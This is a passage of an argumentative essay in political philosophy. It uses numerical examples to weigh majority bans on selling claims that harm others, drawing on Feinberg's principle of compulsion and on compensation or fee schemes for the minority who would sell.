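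Buyers' gains matter even when sales harm other people. If Ben gains 15 from each purchase, he and the seller together gain 25 per sale, while everyone else together loses 19.98. The holders could then do better by bargaining as a group than by banning sales. If they raised the price by 12, each of them would have a net gain of 2.02 after all 1,000 sales, and Ben would still gain 3 on each claim.

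The vote is harder to defend when people differ. Suppose 900 holders would each gain 10 by selling and the other 100 would each gain 50. If everyone sells, the 900 each end up 9.98 worse off and the 100 each end up 30.02 better off, after counting the harm from other people's sales. A ban would pass by 900 votes to 100. The majority would bind themselves, but they would also stop the minority from making a trade that benefits them even after that harm.

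The ban isn't paternalistic, because nobody claims that it is good for the 100. It still needs a justification, and the obvious one is that each of their sales does 19.98 of harm to other people. Feinberg accepts compulsion to secure a shared good when people can't get it any other way and losing it would be a real harm, not just a missed benefit. Losing any say over who controls an army would be such a harm, but disappointment that somebody owns a thousand distant galaxies probably wouldn't be.

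The majority could also compensate the minority. If each of the 900 paid 3.34, the 100 would lose nothing from the ban, and the 900 would still be better off than if everyone sold. Alternatively, the law could allow sales but charge each seller 19.98 and divide the money equally among the other holders. Only the 100 would then sell. They would each end up with 30.02, the same as under free sale, and everyone else would end up where they started.

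Both remedies depend on estimates that officials might be unable to make, especially since people would have reason to exaggerate how much they wanted to sell. If the danger was serious enough to justify a ban anyway, the 100 would bear a loss without compensation.
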